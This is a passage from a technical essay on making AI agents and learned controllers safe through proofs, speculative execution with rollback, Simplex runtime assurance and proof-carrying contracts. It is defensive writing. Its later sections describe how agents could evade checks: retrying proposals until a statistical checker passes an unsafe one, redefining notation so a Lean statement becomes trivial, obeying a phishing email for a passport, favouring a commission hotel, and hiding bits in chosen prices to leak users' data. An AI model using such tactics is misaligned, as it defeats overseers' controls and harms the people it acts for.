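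Each change to the program also requires changes to the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, but one that changed a specification took 12.2 hours. Checking the whole development takes another 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have been willing to repair the proofs every time xv6 was recompiled, so agents made this kind of verification practical.

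Many programming tasks still have no specification to prove a program against. Nobody can write a theorem for "make this page easier to read", and a team whose requirements change every week would have to keep rewriting its theorems. A proof is most worthwhile when the requirements are stable and a small program protects a much larger system. Keel's 6,600 lines had to be proved correct only once, and Keel can now check certificates for any number of eBPF programs in microseconds each.

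## Agents that act ahead and roll back

People can test a program before they use it, but an AI agent that uses tools changes things as it works. It might search a company's records, edit files or book a flight, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If it acts on a wrong guess, it can do damage before anyone checks the guess.

Agents still have a good reason to guess, because they spend so much time waiting. The model takes several seconds to choose an action, the tool takes time to carry it out, and the model can't choose the next action until the result arrives. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives total times of 5 to 30 minutes for a research report and about an hour for a game of chess between two models.

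### Guess, run ahead, compare

Their method pairs a slow "actor", whose responses count, with a fast guesser. The actor is usually a strong model, but it can also be a tool or a person. Each round has four steps:

1. The system sends a request to the actor.
2. While the actor works, the guesser predicts one or more likely responses.
3. For each prediction, the system works out which call it would make next and starts that call immediately.
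4. When the real response arrives, the system works out the real next call. If that call is already running, the system uses its result. Otherwise it discards the early calls and makes the real one.

In chess, for example, the guesser predicts three moves that White might make, and Black starts analysing a reply to each. If White plays one of those three moves, Black's analysis is already under way.

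A correct guess lets two calls run at once, so this method can cut the running time by at most half. If guesses are instant and right with probability p, the long-run saving is p/(1 + p), or a third at p = 0.5. If a guess takes a quarter as long as a real call on average, the saving falls to 27%. By the same model, the guesses and discarded calls add 40% to the cost.

| Task | Correct guesses | Time saved |
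|---|---|---|
| Chess, three guesses per move | 54.7% | 19.5% |
| Online shop | 22–38% | Not measured |
| Web search, three guesses per step | Up to 46% | Not measured |

In the chess games, the same model guessed moves and played them, but it reasoned much less when guessing. A correct guess saved little time if the resulting position was easy. In the shop test, the guesser predicted which records the agent would need to answer a simulated customer's next message. Some guessers took 2 to 3 seconds, while a customer needs about 30 seconds to type a message. The web-search test counted a guess as correct only if its wording exactly matched the actual query, so a rephrasing of the same question counted as wrong.

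The method is safe only if the discarded calls have no outside effects or the system can undo those effects. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the released code to a newer set of shop tasks. The code ran guessed calls on the live data and used the results without checking the guesses. It completed 48.5% of the tasks, compared with 88.6% for the strong model alone. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but the missing safeguards plausibly explain part of the drop.

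### Guessing results as well as actions

AOSpec, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AOSPEC*, also predicts what a slow tool will return. Suppose a coding agent starts tests that take a minute. A small model predicts the output, and the main model starts planning its next step from that prediction. When the real output arrives, AOSpec keeps the plan only if the prediction matches it byte for byte.

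Some results, such as the accuracy of a newly trained model, are almost impossible to predict. AOSpec therefore also guesses future actions and runs them early in forks, which are isolated copies of the agent's working environment. It uses a fork's result only if the main model later issues exactly the same action and the agent's files still match the version the fork started from. It excludes inputs and effects outside the file system.

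AOSpec doesn't have to predict intermediate steps that leave the files unchanged. This helps because when the guesser had to predict every action in a sequence, its accuracy fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five.

A less likely guess can be more useful if it would save more time. In the agents that Chen and colleagues studied, 17% of tool calls took 97% of the tool time. AOSpec therefore ranks each predicted result by its probability multiplied by the time it could save. A result with a 20% chance of saving 60 seconds has an expected saving of 12 seconds, so it ranks above one with a 60% chance of saving 1 second, which has an expected saving of 0.6 seconds. With this ranking, correct predictions covered 60.5 seconds of tool time per task, compared with 47.6 when AOSpec ranked results by probability alone.

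On command-line tasks, AOSpec cut total time by 11.8% when the main model took 20 milliseconds per token, and by 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond. The best competing method cut it by 4.3% and 12.2%. The savings are larger with a faster model because tools then account for more of the waiting. These figures come from replays of recorded runs, which gave every method the same sequence of actions but don't show how live agents would perform.

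### Snapshots and rollback

Copying everything for each fork would be too slow. *Copy-on-write* avoids this, and *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) explains how it works for files. All forks share the original files. When a fork first changes a file, the system copies that file into the fork and makes the change there. If the fork deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the original. To undo all of a fork's changes, the system throws away the fork's copies and markers.

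If programs are running, a rollback has to restore their memory as well as the files, because the memory may refer to files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both together. It saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, which in their tests averaged 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files per step. A snapshot takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for its model anyway, and a rollback takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing systems took roughly a second for a snapshot and half a second for a rollback.

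Some software is much slower to copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to clone a running chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. Forks are also useful in training, where an agent attempts the same tasks many times. *BunshinRL* (2026) predicts tool calls from earlier attempts and runs them in forked workspaces, but only for tasks with slow calls.

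Two popular agent frameworks, LangGraph and LangChain, save only the agent's own state. Restoring that state can erase the agent's record of deleting a file, but it doesn't bring the file back.

### A strong model that reviews a weak one

In the designs so far, the strong model still makes every decision. Wang and colleagues' SpecAgent gives most of the work to a weak model and has the strong one review it.

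Suppose a customer asks an airline to move a flight to Friday. The weak model proposes looking up the customer, the booking and the fare rules, and SpecAgent runs these lookups immediately. The weak model then proposes cancelling the booking. SpecAgent holds this step because it would change the booking, and sends all four steps to the strong model. The strong model accepts the three lookups, rejects the cancellation and proposes changing the date instead.

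A model can read several steps in one pass much faster than it can write them, as in speculative decoding. The table shows the share of tasks completed and SpecAgent's time relative to the strong model working alone.

| Tasks | Weak model alone | SpecAgent | Strong model alone | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| Retail customer service | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 54% |
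| Food delivery | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 69% |
| Business workflows | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 57% |

Total computation rose by between 30% and 87%, mainly because the strong model had to read so much. SpecAgent also needs a fast weak model. When the weak model ran on a single local graphics card and the strong model ran in the cloud, SpecAgent lowered the bill for the strong model, but it saved almost no time with one strong model and was slower with two others.

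### Agreement with a model that may be wrong

AOSpec's check is exact, but it only tests agreement with the main model. It therefore also speeds up the main model's errors, such as deleting the wrong file. Developers call such systems lossless because the systems preserve the original agent's behaviour, including its mistakes. On the business workflows, the strong model alone failed 84.8% of the tasks, so a lossless system built on it would fail just as often.

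SpecAgent doesn't guarantee that the weak model's steps match the ones its reviewer would have chosen. The reviewer accepts any step that looks like a valid move towards the goal. On the retail tasks, requiring the same step instead lowered the success rate from 87.7% to 82.5%, because the reviewer rejected good work. But the reviewer is a language model and can accept a bad step. The weak model can also choose among all the steps that the reviewer would accept, whereas a guesser in AOSpec can't choose which actions are committed.

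### What it takes to undo an action

How far an agent can safely run ahead depends on what it would take to undo each action.

| Kind of action | Example | How to undo it | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an order | Discard the result, though the server may keep a record | Ahead, within limits |
| Change in a copy | Edit a file in a fork | Discard the copy | Ahead |
| Change that allows compensation | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee | Ahead, if the cost of undoing it is acceptable |
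| Irreversible action | Send a message | Impossible | Only at the commit point |

Compensation means taking a second action to counteract the first. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Their system makes the reservations immediately but holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If a reservation fails, the system cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a fee, and another customer may have found the hotel full in the meantime.

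In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix released all the valid ones and none of the others. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, agents using Atomix completed 57% of retail tasks without leaving unwanted side effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53%, but that method can't recall an email. Atomix depends on developers putting each tool in the right category, because a bank transfer labeled as reversible will go out early.

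A guesser's high confidence does not make it safe for an agent to take irreversible actions early. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, simulated this with drafts based on a user's earlier calls. In streams of 400 calls, running every draft caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions, and running unsafe drafts only at high confidence still caused 40. Holding every call to a tool labelled unsafe delayed about 41 correct calls and caused no wrong irreversible actions, which follows directly from the rule. Confidence was a poor guide because a request to pay one person can look almost the same as an earlier request to pay another.

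They also warn against treating every *idempotent* action as safe. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but the owner still loses the file if the agent picked the wrong one.

Some changes need no rollback because a later decision replaces them. Ye and colleagues let a guesser adjust an operating-system setting every second while a stronger model took 10 to 15 seconds to decide. After they deliberately chose a bad setting, the guesser's quick corrections brought typical slow response times down to 38 milliseconds, compared with 54 for the stronger model alone. But the guesses took effect before any check, so a bad one would have slowed the computer until the next adjustment.

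SpecAgent makes a similar compromise with messages. On the customer-service tasks, it sent the weak model's replies without review, even though nobody can unsend them. Holding replies for review more than tripled the number of calls to the strong model and lowered the success rate. The customers were simulated, so a false promise did no harm, but a real airline might have to honour one.

Few systems provide a way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

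### Reads that leave traces

A read leaves the data unchanged, but somebody else may see the request. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) describes a tenant who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs. It also guesses at follow-up questions and searches for available apartments, eviction law and loan rates. It discards those results, but the companies that received the queries can keep them. They could infer that the tenant may face eviction and need money, which the tenant never said.

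The leak was measured by asking another model to identify the sensitive topic behind each of 30 tasks from the queries alone. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also ran guesses. Limiting the guesses to read-only tools made no difference. Replacing revealing words before sending a query reduced the success rate to 53%, and answering guessed queries from a local source reduced it to 42%. Deleting the queries afterwards didn't help, because the companies already had them. The Spectre attack similarly exploits traces of work that a processor has discarded.

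Ordinary tool calls reveal personal information too. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), an attacker who saw no calls correctly inferred 14% of users' personal attributes, while one who saw 21 to 40 calls correctly inferred 29%.

Extra reads can also cost money and use up quotas. The agent in the tenancy study made four outside calls per task with guessing and one without. If a service charged 1 cent per call and allowed 100 calls an hour, guessing would raise the price of a task from 1 cent to 4 cents, and the agent would reach the limit after 25 tasks instead of 100. It would then have to wait before making a call it needed.

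### A refund with a commit point

Suppose a customer writes that a 40-euro kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The strong model takes 4 seconds to make each decision, each lookup takes 3 seconds, and the payment takes 2. Working step by step, the agent decides to fetch the order, fetches it, decides to fetch the refund policy, fetches it, decides on the refund and pays. This takes 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 20 seconds.

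A cheap model can guess both lookups from the customer's message. If the system runs them during the first decision, their results are ready when the strong model calls them, and the total time falls to 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 seconds. The cheap model also drafts a 40-euro refund and a confirmation email. The system keeps both drafts in a private copy, so no money moves and the customer sees nothing.

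Once the strong model has decided, the agent reaches the commit point, where a trusted program takes over:

1. It compares the draft with the strong model's decision. If the strong model chose 30 euros because the customer had already received a 10-euro discount, the program discards the draft refund and email and uses the strong model's versions.
2. It checks that the order hasn't changed since the agent read it. If a colleague has just refunded the customer by phone, the agent has to start again from the new record.
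3. It sends the payment with an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. If the connection drops, the program can try again without paying twice.
4. It sends the email after the payment service confirms the refund.

Paying during the last decision would save another 2 seconds, but a wrong guess would then send money that the strong model had never approved. The idempotency key wouldn't help, because it only prevents a second payment.

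After the commit point, the system can no longer roll back. *Cordon* (2026), another design for agents, has the same limit. It restores local data exactly, but once an action has reached the outside world, it can only record the action or compensate for it. If the strong model misread the refund policy, the program's checks would all pass and the customer would still get the wrong amount. The shop could ask for the money back and send a correction, but the customer would already have read the first email. To catch such a mistake in advance, the program would need a rule that doesn't depend on either model's judgement, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid.

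## Learned controllers with a verified fallback

When a learned model drives a car, a program has to check each steering command within a fraction of a second, because the car keeps moving during the check. An online shop, by contrast, can hold a refund for a few seconds while a program checks it. The car also needs something else to steer it when the model's command fails the check.

The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified controller is always ready to take over. For each command from the unverified controller, a decision module predicts the state the machine would be in one step later. The module passes the command on unaltered if that state is safe and otherwise uses the backup's command,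 as described in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022).

Engineers call designs of this kind runtime assurance. The guesser can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). As recently as 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

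In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program may rearrange a list but not add, change or delete anything in it. If the result is out of order or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. In control, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct, but the decision module only needs to check that the command leaves the machine in a state that the fallback can handle.

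The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its second controller is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20^2/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the fallback needs 50 metres to stop the car.

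The decision module checks a new command every 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres. With the obstacle 53 metres away, the learned controller proposes keeping the same speed. That would leave 51 metres, which is enough to stop, so the command passes. If the controller proposed accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach 20.3 metres per second and need 51.4 metres to stop, with only 51.0 left, so the module would reject the command.

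At 51 metres, even keeping the same speed fails the check because it would leave only 49 metres. The fallback takes over and stops the car with a metre to spare.

If the module waited until the obstacle was 30 metres away to switch to the fallback, the car would travel 10 metres before the brakes acted. It would then brake for the remaining 20 metres and hit the obstacle at √(20^2 − 2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 metres per second, or 51 km/h. The car hasn't hit anything when the fallback takes over, but the fallback can no longer prevent the crash. The module therefore has to test whether the fallback could still succeed after the next step.

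The guarantee also depends on the braking rate the module assumes. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the fallback needs 90 metres to stop. A module that assumed a dry road would still hand over control at 51 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

### What changes in the physical world

When a learned controller drives a car, the system has to check every command before executing it, because it can't undo the car's movement the way a processor discards its work after a wrong guess or an agent throws away a copied file.

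The system also has to issue a command at every step, whereas a proof search can end without an answer. An aircraft's control surfaces are always in some position, so a safe command has to be ready whenever the module rejects one. A late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. If the check in the braking example took an extra half second, the car would travel another 10 metres before the fallback could start.

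A learned controller that used up all the processor time, or overwrote the fallback's memory, could cause a crash without getting a bad command approved. Sha therefore requires that the verified parts meet their deadlines and that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt them.

If these conditions hold and the physical model is right, a bad controller only reduces performance, because the fallback takes over more often and the machine moves more slowly or stops. But whether a fallback is safe can depend on where the machine is. Braking to a halt, for example, is sensible in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

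### Tests on a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, deliberately stopped training a robot's controller too early to test whether Simplex could still keep the robot within a safe distance of its path. The limit was 1 metre, as it would be on a pavement 2 metres wide. On a simulated track with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path without Simplex and up to 0.94 metres with it. Simplex also reduced the average speed from 0.81 to 0.50 metres per second, partly because the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over.

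The 0.94-metre result was within the limit but more than their analysis had predicted. In about 1.2 million simulations, the fallback had never let the robot stray more than 0.68 metres when it started from a state they counted as recoverable. Those simulations hadn't covered corners as sharp as the ones on the track.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) later calculated, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, which states two fallback controllers could recover from. They then caused faults by reversing the main controller's steering. In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, the module only had to look one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within 1 metre of the path in all 4,000 runs.

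The physical robot didn't behave as the equations predicted, which leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The table combines the results from all the circular test tracks.

| How far ahead the module looked | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
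| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Looking further ahead made the module hand over control earlier, which left a margin for effects missing from the equations. But the researchers found the right margin by trial and error, so the evidence that 0.75 seconds is enough comes from 70 interventions, not from the proof.

They also tested a neural network trained to drive by imitating a person. On an urban track, with the module looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres in three runs. Excluding the start and end of the route, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

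Over 81,749 decisions, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, while the robot needed a command every 50 milliseconds. Jäger and colleagues note that the gap between the average and the worst case still needs a proper timing analysis, since the longest time measured in a test isn't a guaranteed maximum.

### Unnecessary stops and missed destinations

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a learned driving model in a simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the model had given on an empty road while an obstacle was in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer, but braked in time in all ten when a safety layer detected obstacles by a simpler, verified method. A checker like this can still make a machine useless if it rejects too much.

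They then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where the car could safely pass it. The learned model alone finished the route every time, but with the safety layer the car finished only one run in ten. The layer couldn't determine which lane the obstacle was in, so it braked.

When Bansal and colleagues let the layer use the learned model's estimate of the lane markings, the car finished seven runs in ten. But the layer then depends partly on the model it is meant to check, and it may not brake if the model puts the obstacle in the wrong lane. They argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, and they prove that the extra risk arises only if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. In their tests, however, both estimates came from the same neural network, so a joint failure seems plausible. Their guarantee also assumes that the brakes and sensors work and that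 obstacles don't move towards the car.

A car can also avoid every collision and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty instructions that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these failures, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%. The first monitor had a specification gap, because it worked as specified but its specification covered only driving safety.

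### A guesser that can try again

The braking check gives a definite yes or no, but some systems judge each command with a statistical test, such as a learned critic or a set of random simulations. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe command 5% of the time. Many systems let the model propose another command after a rejection, so the overall chance of passing an unsafe command can exceed 5%.

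Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how likely an unsafe command is to get through if every proposal is unsafe and the tests are independent. If the test catches each unsafe command with probability 0.95, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, after ten tries and 0.92 after 50. Even a model that isn't hostile can get an unsafe command through by trying different commands until one passes.

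Repeating Freivalds' check has the opposite effect, because a wrong matrix product is accepted only if it passes every round, while here the guesser needs to pass only once.

The tests may not be independent. If they all rely on the same wrong speed reading, they may all make the same mistake, and retrying then leaves the probability of at least one mistake at 5%. In the worst case, the mistakes never coincide, and that probability rises to 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. A designer who knows only that each test has a 5% error rate can't tell which case applies.

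### Certifying the safe actions first

In Wan and colleagues' method, the checker works out a set of safe actions before it checks any proposal. It starts with every state the sensor readings allow and keeps only the actions that would be safe in all of them.

In the braking example on a dry road, suppose the sensors show that the obstacle is between 52 and 54 metres away. At 52 metres, the car can keep its speed for one more step, which leaves exactly the 50 metres the fallback needs, but it can't accelerate. The certified set therefore contains every command that doesn't increase the speed. If the obstacle really is in that range, all of these commands are safe, however many proposals the learned controller makes.

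The checker can still be wrong if the obstacle is outside the range. If that happens 5% of the time, the chance of an unsafe command getting through in a given step is at most 5%, however many proposals the controller makes. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough. A guesser that knows the true state and the certified set can propose any unsafe action in the set, so its chance of getting one through equals the chance that the set contains one.

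The ranges for everything the checker measures have to be right at the same time. If a robot has 13 independent measurements, and the range for each is right 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right only 0.95^13 = 51% of the time.

Small risks also add up over time. A robot that needs 20 commands a second needs 72,000 an hour. If the certified set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe action at each step, the risk could be as high as 7.2% per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating ranges that hold for the whole journey with a known probability, then computing the safe set from those ranges without further statistical tests.

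This guarantee holds only if the model can't bypass the check. The machine carries out a proposed action only if it is in the certified set and otherwise switches to the fallback, and the model has no other way to control the motors. Skipping the check when the model outputs a high confidence score would break the guarantee, because a hostile model could always output a high score. The model can safely suggest removing actions from the set, because that can't make an unsafe action acceptable.

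Under these conditions, engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument. The result is a theorem rather than a test on a real machine, and it assumes that engineers can compute the safe actions and build a reliable fallback.

### When two situations look alike

Suppose the sensors can't tell a dry road from a slippery one, and the car is 91 metres from the obstacle. Keeping the same speed for one more step would leave 89 metres. That is enough on a dry road, where the car needs 50, but not on a slippery one, where it needs 90.

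A checker that approves the command will be wrong on every slippery road, and one that rejects it will stop the car unnecessarily on every dry road. Choosing at random only divides the errors between the two. In general, Wan and colleagues prove that

a + b + d ≥ 1,

where a is the chance of approving the command when it is unsafe and b is the chance of rejecting it when it is safe. The last term, d, measures how well the observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the checker can always tell them apart. If d is 0, no checker can make both errors rare, however clever it is or however long it observes.

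A better sensor helps only to the extent that it distinguishes dry roads from slippery ones. Suppose a new sensor identifies 30% of dry roads and never classifies a slippery road as dry, so that d = 0.3. A checker that never approves an unsafe command must still reject at least 70% of the safe ones.

Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the car off the road whenever it might be slippery, or by allowing only actions that are safe on both surfaces, such as driving more slowly. At 10 metres per second, the car could stop within 25 metres even on the slippery road.

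If no proposal is safe in both situations, the fallback has to take over. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, used this approach in a laboratory where computer-controlled cars had been colliding. The improved camera system reports a confidence level for each car's location, and the cars stop when confidence is low.

The fallback also has to work on both roads. Braking at 91 metres stops the car on either one, but if the checker waited until 60 metres to determine which road the car was on, it would be too late to stop on the slippery one.

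## Agents that must prove each action allowed

A car's decision module has only milliseconds to decide whether a command is safe. An agent that books hotels can usually wait several seconds, so its checker can require the agent to do the hard part and submit a proof that each action is allowed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes such a system, which applies the idea of Necula's proof-carrying code to an agent's individual actions instead of whole programs.

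The system is meant for two situations. People may want to let their own assistant act for them, even though it makes mistakes and may obey instructions hidden in a web page. Or they may hire an agent from another company, which might put that company's interests first. The system blocks breaches of contract in advance because money can't repair every harm, and the prospect of a court ordering compensation, as it can when a person breaks a contract, may not influence an agent.

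The agent is the guesser, and the proof it attaches to each tool call is the certificate. A trusted program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof with Lean's kernel and makes the call only if the proof is valid. The agent runs in an isolated environment, with no passwords of its own and no other way to act on the outside world.

### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Their contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

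- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency. It pays the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

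The agent in this example repeatedly tries to get around the contract:

| The agent's call | Allowed? | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | No | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Yes | The rating is 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Yes | The recorded 5 comes back |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Yes | The rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for 900 euros | Yes | The total is now 900 euros |
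| Send the passport to an address from an email | No | The address isn't the consulate's |
| Collect the 300 euros early | No | The visa is still pending |
| Collect the 300 euros after the visa arrives | Yes | The agency receives the money |

For the Aurora booking, the agent has to prove that all three clauses will hold whatever happens during the call, which takes one line of Lean. The total stays at 0 if the booking fails and rises to 900 euros if it goes through. Both totals are below 2,000, the recorded rating is above 7, and the passport stays where it is.

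In the email, an attacker poses as a visa office and asks for the passport. The agent tries to obey, but before sending the passport it must prove that the passport will still have gone only to the consulate. Sending it would make that false, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also can't paste the passport's contents into another message, because it never sees them.

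### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement itself, since an agent that chose its own could prove something true but irrelevant. A trick like the redefined plus sign would work here too. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have already made a hard statement trivial by changing the notation in a Lean submission system. The Airlock can prevent this by building the statement directly in the form the kernel uses.

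The proof also has to hold for every possibility the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent knew only that the family had committed between 1,300 and 1,500 euros so far. It could prove that a 500-euro booking was safe, because the new total would be at most 2,000. It couldn't prove this for a 600-euro booking, even if the family had actually committed only 1,300, because as far as the agent knew, the new total could be 2,100.

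The agent must also prove that the Airlock's description of the tool allows at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, a call that the description didn't cover would pass automatically, because the statement about it would be vacuously true.

Prices and bookings can change while the agent looks for a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock regularly runs a control routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each proof must remain valid for a stated number of runs of this routine, after which it expires.

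The control routine is the fallback, and it has to act early enough to keep the agent within its limit. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs with a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, stopping them takes up to 5 minutes, and the routine runs every 10 minutes. If the bill is 75 euros when the routine runs, it has to stop the jobs then, because the bill could reach 95 euros by the next run and 105 by the time the jobs stopped.

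Requiring a proof for each action can allow more actions than a simple rule does. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within the 2,000-euro budget, but it forbids spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, which totals only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if their required statement is false for a call, no safe rule with the same information and tool descriptions can allow that call.

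In this example, though, a program that kept a running total would allow the same bookings without proofs. Proofs are more useful when no program can check a clause in every case. For instance, no program can determine for every possible script whether the script will ever delete a file, but an agent may be able to prove that its own script won't.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including during a call, whatever the agent requests or submits as proof. With some further assumptions, the protection covers what happens in the world as well as what the Airlock records.

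The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. An agent that finds no proofs does nothing, and the family gets no trip. A hostile agent could also spend the whole 2,000 euros on hotel rooms and never apply for the visa. Every clause would hold, but the family would get back only the 300 euros and whatever the hotels agreed to refund.

The full guarantee has seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What the parties can do about it |
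|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | Require several independent checkers to agree |
| The Airlock follows its published program | Inspect the code and verify that the machine is running it |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the control routine keeps it in one | Require a proof before the contract starts |
| The tool descriptions cover everything that can happen during a call | Prove this for the Airlock's own code and get commitments from outside services |
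| The Airlock's records match the world | Make the payment company answer for its charges and the hotel for its rooms |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | Make the Airlock's provider responsible for isolating it |
| The clauses capture what the parties want | Look for unwanted outcomes before signing and accept some remaining risk |

Ciliberto and colleagues break these assumptions down into narrower conditions. The parties then prove each condition, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. They also agree in advance what happens if a condition fails. Making a payment company liable for overcharging gives the family someone to claim from, but it isn't evidence that the company will charge correctly.

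To keep its records accurate, the Airlock enters each booking's spending limit in a ledger before it sends the payment instruction. If it waited for the receipt, an agent could commit 3,000 euros by making two 1,500-euro bookings before either was recorded. The payment company must also keep each charge within its limit. If the company can exceed the limit by up to 5%, the ledger must record 945 euros for a 900-euro booking.

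The Airlock can verify that a hotel confirmation came from the booking service, but it can't make the hotel keep the room.

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean, which confirms that the guarantees follow from explicitly stated assumptions. The formalisation can't show that a particular hotel or payment company will satisfy those assumptions.

None of the assumptions is about the agent's motives or abilities, so the parties can replace the agent without repeating the argument. However, a more capable agent can make an assumption less likely to hold. After the kernel flaws of 2026, an agent trying to get the passport could plausibly look for a way to prove a false statement.

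### Judgement inside the contract

No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties choose an "expert" when they sign. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its ratings count as true. The agent's proof therefore shows that the model gave the Aurora an 8, but the family still has to trust that rating.

A hotel could write its description to get a favorable rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model on borderline and misleading examples, specifying which evidence it receives and limiting repeated attempts. The Airlock already returns the recorded rating if the agent requests another rating for the same hotel with the same evidence.

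But the agent can still keep submitting bad hotels until the model overrates one, just as a learned controller can keep proposing commands until an unsafe one passes. The family could then end up in a bad hotel even though the Airlock checked every proof correctly.

The agent also keeps a lot of freedom. If a partner hotel rated 7 costs 600 euros a night and another hotel rated 9 costs 400, the agent can choose the partner for all three nights and stay within the budget. The commission that led it to try the Belvedere can still influence which permitted hotel it books. The formal version of the contract doesn't even require the three nights to be in the same city.

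The agent can also use this freedom to send hidden messages. If a room costs 500 euros, the agent could set the maximum price at any whole number from 500 to 627. Those 128 choices let it send 7 bits per booking to an accomplice who sees the maximum price. The bits might encode something the agent read in the family's email.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI systems to find gaps in a contract before anyone signs it. The systems would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but nobody wants. One of their examples is a trip whose flight and hotel are on different dates. People would still have to judge whether the corrected contract matches what they intend.

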